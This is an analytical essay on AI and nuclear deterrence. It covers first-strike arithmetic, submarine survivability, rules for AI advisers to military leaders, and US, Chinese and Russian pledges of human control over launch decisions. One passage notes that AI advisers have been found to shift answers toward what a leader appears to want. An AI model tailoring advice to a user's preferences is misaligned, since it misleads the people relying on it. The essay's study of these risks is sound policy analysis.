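If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each missile submarine at sea, and the chances are independent, it has an 81% chance of destroying both of two submarines and a 73% chance of destroying all three of three. A leader who sees a 20% chance that his enemy is about to attack needs a 79.2% chance of success to strike first, so a third submarine would deter him. But Britain needs four submarines to keep one always on patrol, which makes this protection expensive. Land-based launchers are cheaper to disperse.

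Quieter submarines also help. In the simplest case, where sound spreads evenly in all directions, cutting a submarine's noise to a quarter halves the distance at which an enemy can hear it, so the enemy needs about twice as many searchers. But a quiet submarine can also approach a rival's coast unnoticed and fire with only minutes of warning. Its owner could promise to keep it far away, but could hardly prove this without revealing where it was.

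The main protections for the nuclear command system are regular searches for flaws and separate channels that don't share software. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* lists a policy brief by Julia Berghofer on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state checks the safety, security and reliability of its own nuclear weapons. She wants France and Britain to be more open about these reviews. A government could announce that it had done a review without revealing the flaws it found.

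Some of the best defences against biological attack, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks, work whatever the disease is, so they protect people before anyone has identified the germ. They also look less like preparation for an attack than a secret vaccine does. A government that shared its vaccines with rivals would remove much of the suspicion about them, because they would no longer protect only its own side.

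Attribution can deter attacks even when it is far from certain. In the earlier example of a covert attack, any chance of punishment above 6% made the attack not worth the risk. AI can help investigators, but they also need training and quick access to the site.

### Correcting the leader's estimate

Suppose a planning staff puts the chance of success at 99.5%, and a separate team with its own data and software puts it at 90%. A leader who trusts both equally arrives at about 94.8%, and in the base case he holds back. One dissenting team can change his decision because the base case requires such a high chance of success before he strikes. The same dissent would not stop a leader who expected to lose 500 by waiting, since he would need only a 49.5% chance.

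The staff can also test the software on forecasts they can soon check, such as which launchers will leave their garrison this week. Out of 300 forecasts made with 99% confidence, a well-calibrated program should get about three wrong, while one that is right only 95% of the time would get about 15 wrong. The staff can use this test to detect overconfidence on easier forecasts, but not to learn how well the program would predict a first strike.

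A few rules for AI advisers would address faults that experiments have already found:

- Analysts write down their own estimate before they see the machine's.
- They ask the model the same question twice, once suggesting that the leader wants to attack and once that he doesn't, and distrust the answer if it changes.
- They show the leader every run, not the one they prefer.
- The options always include waiting and negotiating.

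The last rule addresses a concern raised by Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), he warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions.

Leaders could practise with software designed to be wrong sometimes, as pilots practise with failed instruments. The experiment that compared people at the American military academy with the public suggests that training reduces automation bias, although part of the difference may come from who chooses a military career.

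All these rules depend on a leader who wants to know the truth. Rivals have little influence over that, but they can share methods for testing AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share such methods. Each side would benefit if the other's generals had a more realistic idea of what their software could do.

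### Making it safer to wait

If a phone call lowers a leader's estimate that his enemy is about to attack from 20% to 5%, his threshold for striking first rises from 79.2% to 94.1%. But a government that was planning an attack would also deny it, so a bare denial should not change his mind. The caller has to offer something the leader can check, such as technical details of a program that has got out of control. The other side also has to take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

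Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would reduce the danger from false alarms, but a state that gave up launch on warning would need other weapons that could survive the loss of its silos. The United States could take this step more safely than China, whose submarines are easier to find. States could also store warheads apart from their missiles, which would give leaders hours more to decide whether to launch. In a crisis, though, each side would fear that the other had started putting its warheads back on.

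He also proposes that these states agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. This would rule out threatening nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack, a threat Russia and India still make. China prefers an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). A rival that doubts such a promise will still consider what the other side's weapons can do.

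#### Limits on submarine hunting and missile defence

During the Cold War, some analysts proposed sanctuaries where missile submarines could patrol without anyone hunting them. But navies use the same sonar and attack submarines to hunt missile submarines and to protect their own ships. The enemy would also know roughly where to look if the agreement broke down.

Missile defence is easier to limit, because ground-based interceptors and their radars are large and visible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each, at a single site. The United States withdrew in 2002. In 2025 China and Russia said in a joint statement that Golden Dome undermined the balance between offence and defence. They also objected to plans to stop missiles before launch, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end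 to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*.

A limit of 100 interceptors would leave the United States some protection against North Korea. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of success, 100 of them would have about a 69% chance of stopping all 20 warheads in an attack without decoys, but almost no chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack with 100. The limit would reassure Russia more than China, which might have only a few dozen warheads left after a first strike.

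### What governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

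In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, a non-binding call for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. None of the five original nuclear powers supported it, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The American, British and French governments had already promised human control, so they were probably objecting to outside rules rather than defending automated launch.

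In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the US account uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese account uses "AI". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that before the channel can work, both governments will need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree which ones to share with each other.

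#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

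Vladimir Putin joined them the same day for the first meeting of all three leaders. In their joint statement, published in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The statement gives no date for the dialogue and doesn't mention AI. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985.

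The three leaders announced no arms-control negotiations, which Trump had long wanted and China still rejects because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China's foreign minister promised further coordination between officials, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The meeting may therefore still lead to something more specific.

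### What human control leaves out

Promises of human control cover the order to launch, but not the intelligence, targeting or advice behind it. A president who personally orders a first strike has kept such a promise, even if AI found the enemy's launchers, planned the attack and recommended it. These promises still have some value because they rule out letting a machine launch on its own and may keep officers who can refuse an order in the launch process.

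Perry World House observes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow launch by an algorithm, although they have not formally renounced it. The phrase "human control" is also vague enough to cover both an officer who studies the raw data for an hour and one who has 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

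Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes a rule that only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. This would reduce the danger of an accidental attack, but a leader could still order a deliberate one. A ban on all such attacks would better protect each country's ability to retaliate after a first strike.

Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Designers would face an old problem in nuclear command, because anything that reliably stops a mistaken launch might also stop a genuine order to retaliate. An enemy might try to trigger the firebreak during a first strike.

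### Checking promises about software

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and each could count the other's silos by satellite in between. A state would have needed years to build enough extra missiles to cheat on a large scale. But it could remove a software requirement for human approval in minutes and restore it before the next visit. Inspectors who read the code would also learn how to attack it, so no government is likely to let them see it.

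States could check some of each other's physical safeguards. A launch circuit that needs two people to turn separate switches is easier to inspect than a program that requires human approval, though its owner could later add a bypass. States could also invite observers to exercises in which officers receive a false warning and have to reject it. Neither measure would show how a rival's targeting software works, which a state that fears attack most wants to know.

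Confidence-building measures avoid part of this problem because they are voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and easier to contact. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) places the American and Chinese talks in this category, since they include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of power. A good precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. Captains could see whether the other side kept that promise, but they would not be able to observe a rival's software in the same way.

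### Why would the leading state accept limits?

A country that is ahead in AI has a reason to refuse limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China may suspect that limits would make that lead permanent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any deal.

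The leading state's best reason to accept restraint is its own safety. Suppose better tracking of Chinese launchers gives Washington an advantage worth 5, but China responds by adopting launch on warning. If that adds one percentage point to the chance of a mistaken war, which Washington would count as a loss of 1000, the expected loss is 10, twice the gain. These numbers are illustrative, and a president who thought the added risk was a tenth as large would keep tracking. The argument for restraint therefore depends on convincing the president that a rival's fear endangers his own country.

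### Which proposals have a realistic chance?

Measures that a state can take alone have the best prospects. A state can protect its communications, review its command systems and set rules for AI advisers without a treaty, and it benefits from doing so even if its rivals do nothing.

Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have a better chance than traditional arms control. Treaties between two superpowers are hard to adapt to three rivals, and in 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Concern about AI, by contrast, has already produced some cooperation. Perry World House also argues that an agreement made now could stay relevant for years despite the speed of AI development, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. That argument is persuasive for launch systems, but less so for cyber tools and chatbots,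 which military staff can start using within weeks.

A formal promise to keep launch decisions under human control looks achievable because most nuclear states already claim to follow that principle. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. One useful safeguard would be to require evidence of an attack from two sources that do not share software. An incident channel also has a fair chance, now that Trump and Xi have approved one, and Sisson's rule on cyberattacks could follow. Although neither government could verify that the other had complied, neither would want a machine to start a nuclear crisis by accident.

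Limits on missile defence would do more to reassure Russia and China, but Golden Dome is Trump's own project and he is unlikely to give it up in negotiations. Cost or failed tests may keep the United States from building most of the planned orbital interceptors. Russia and China cannot count on that, because new missile submarines take many years to build and they have to decide now how many warheads they may need in the 2030s.
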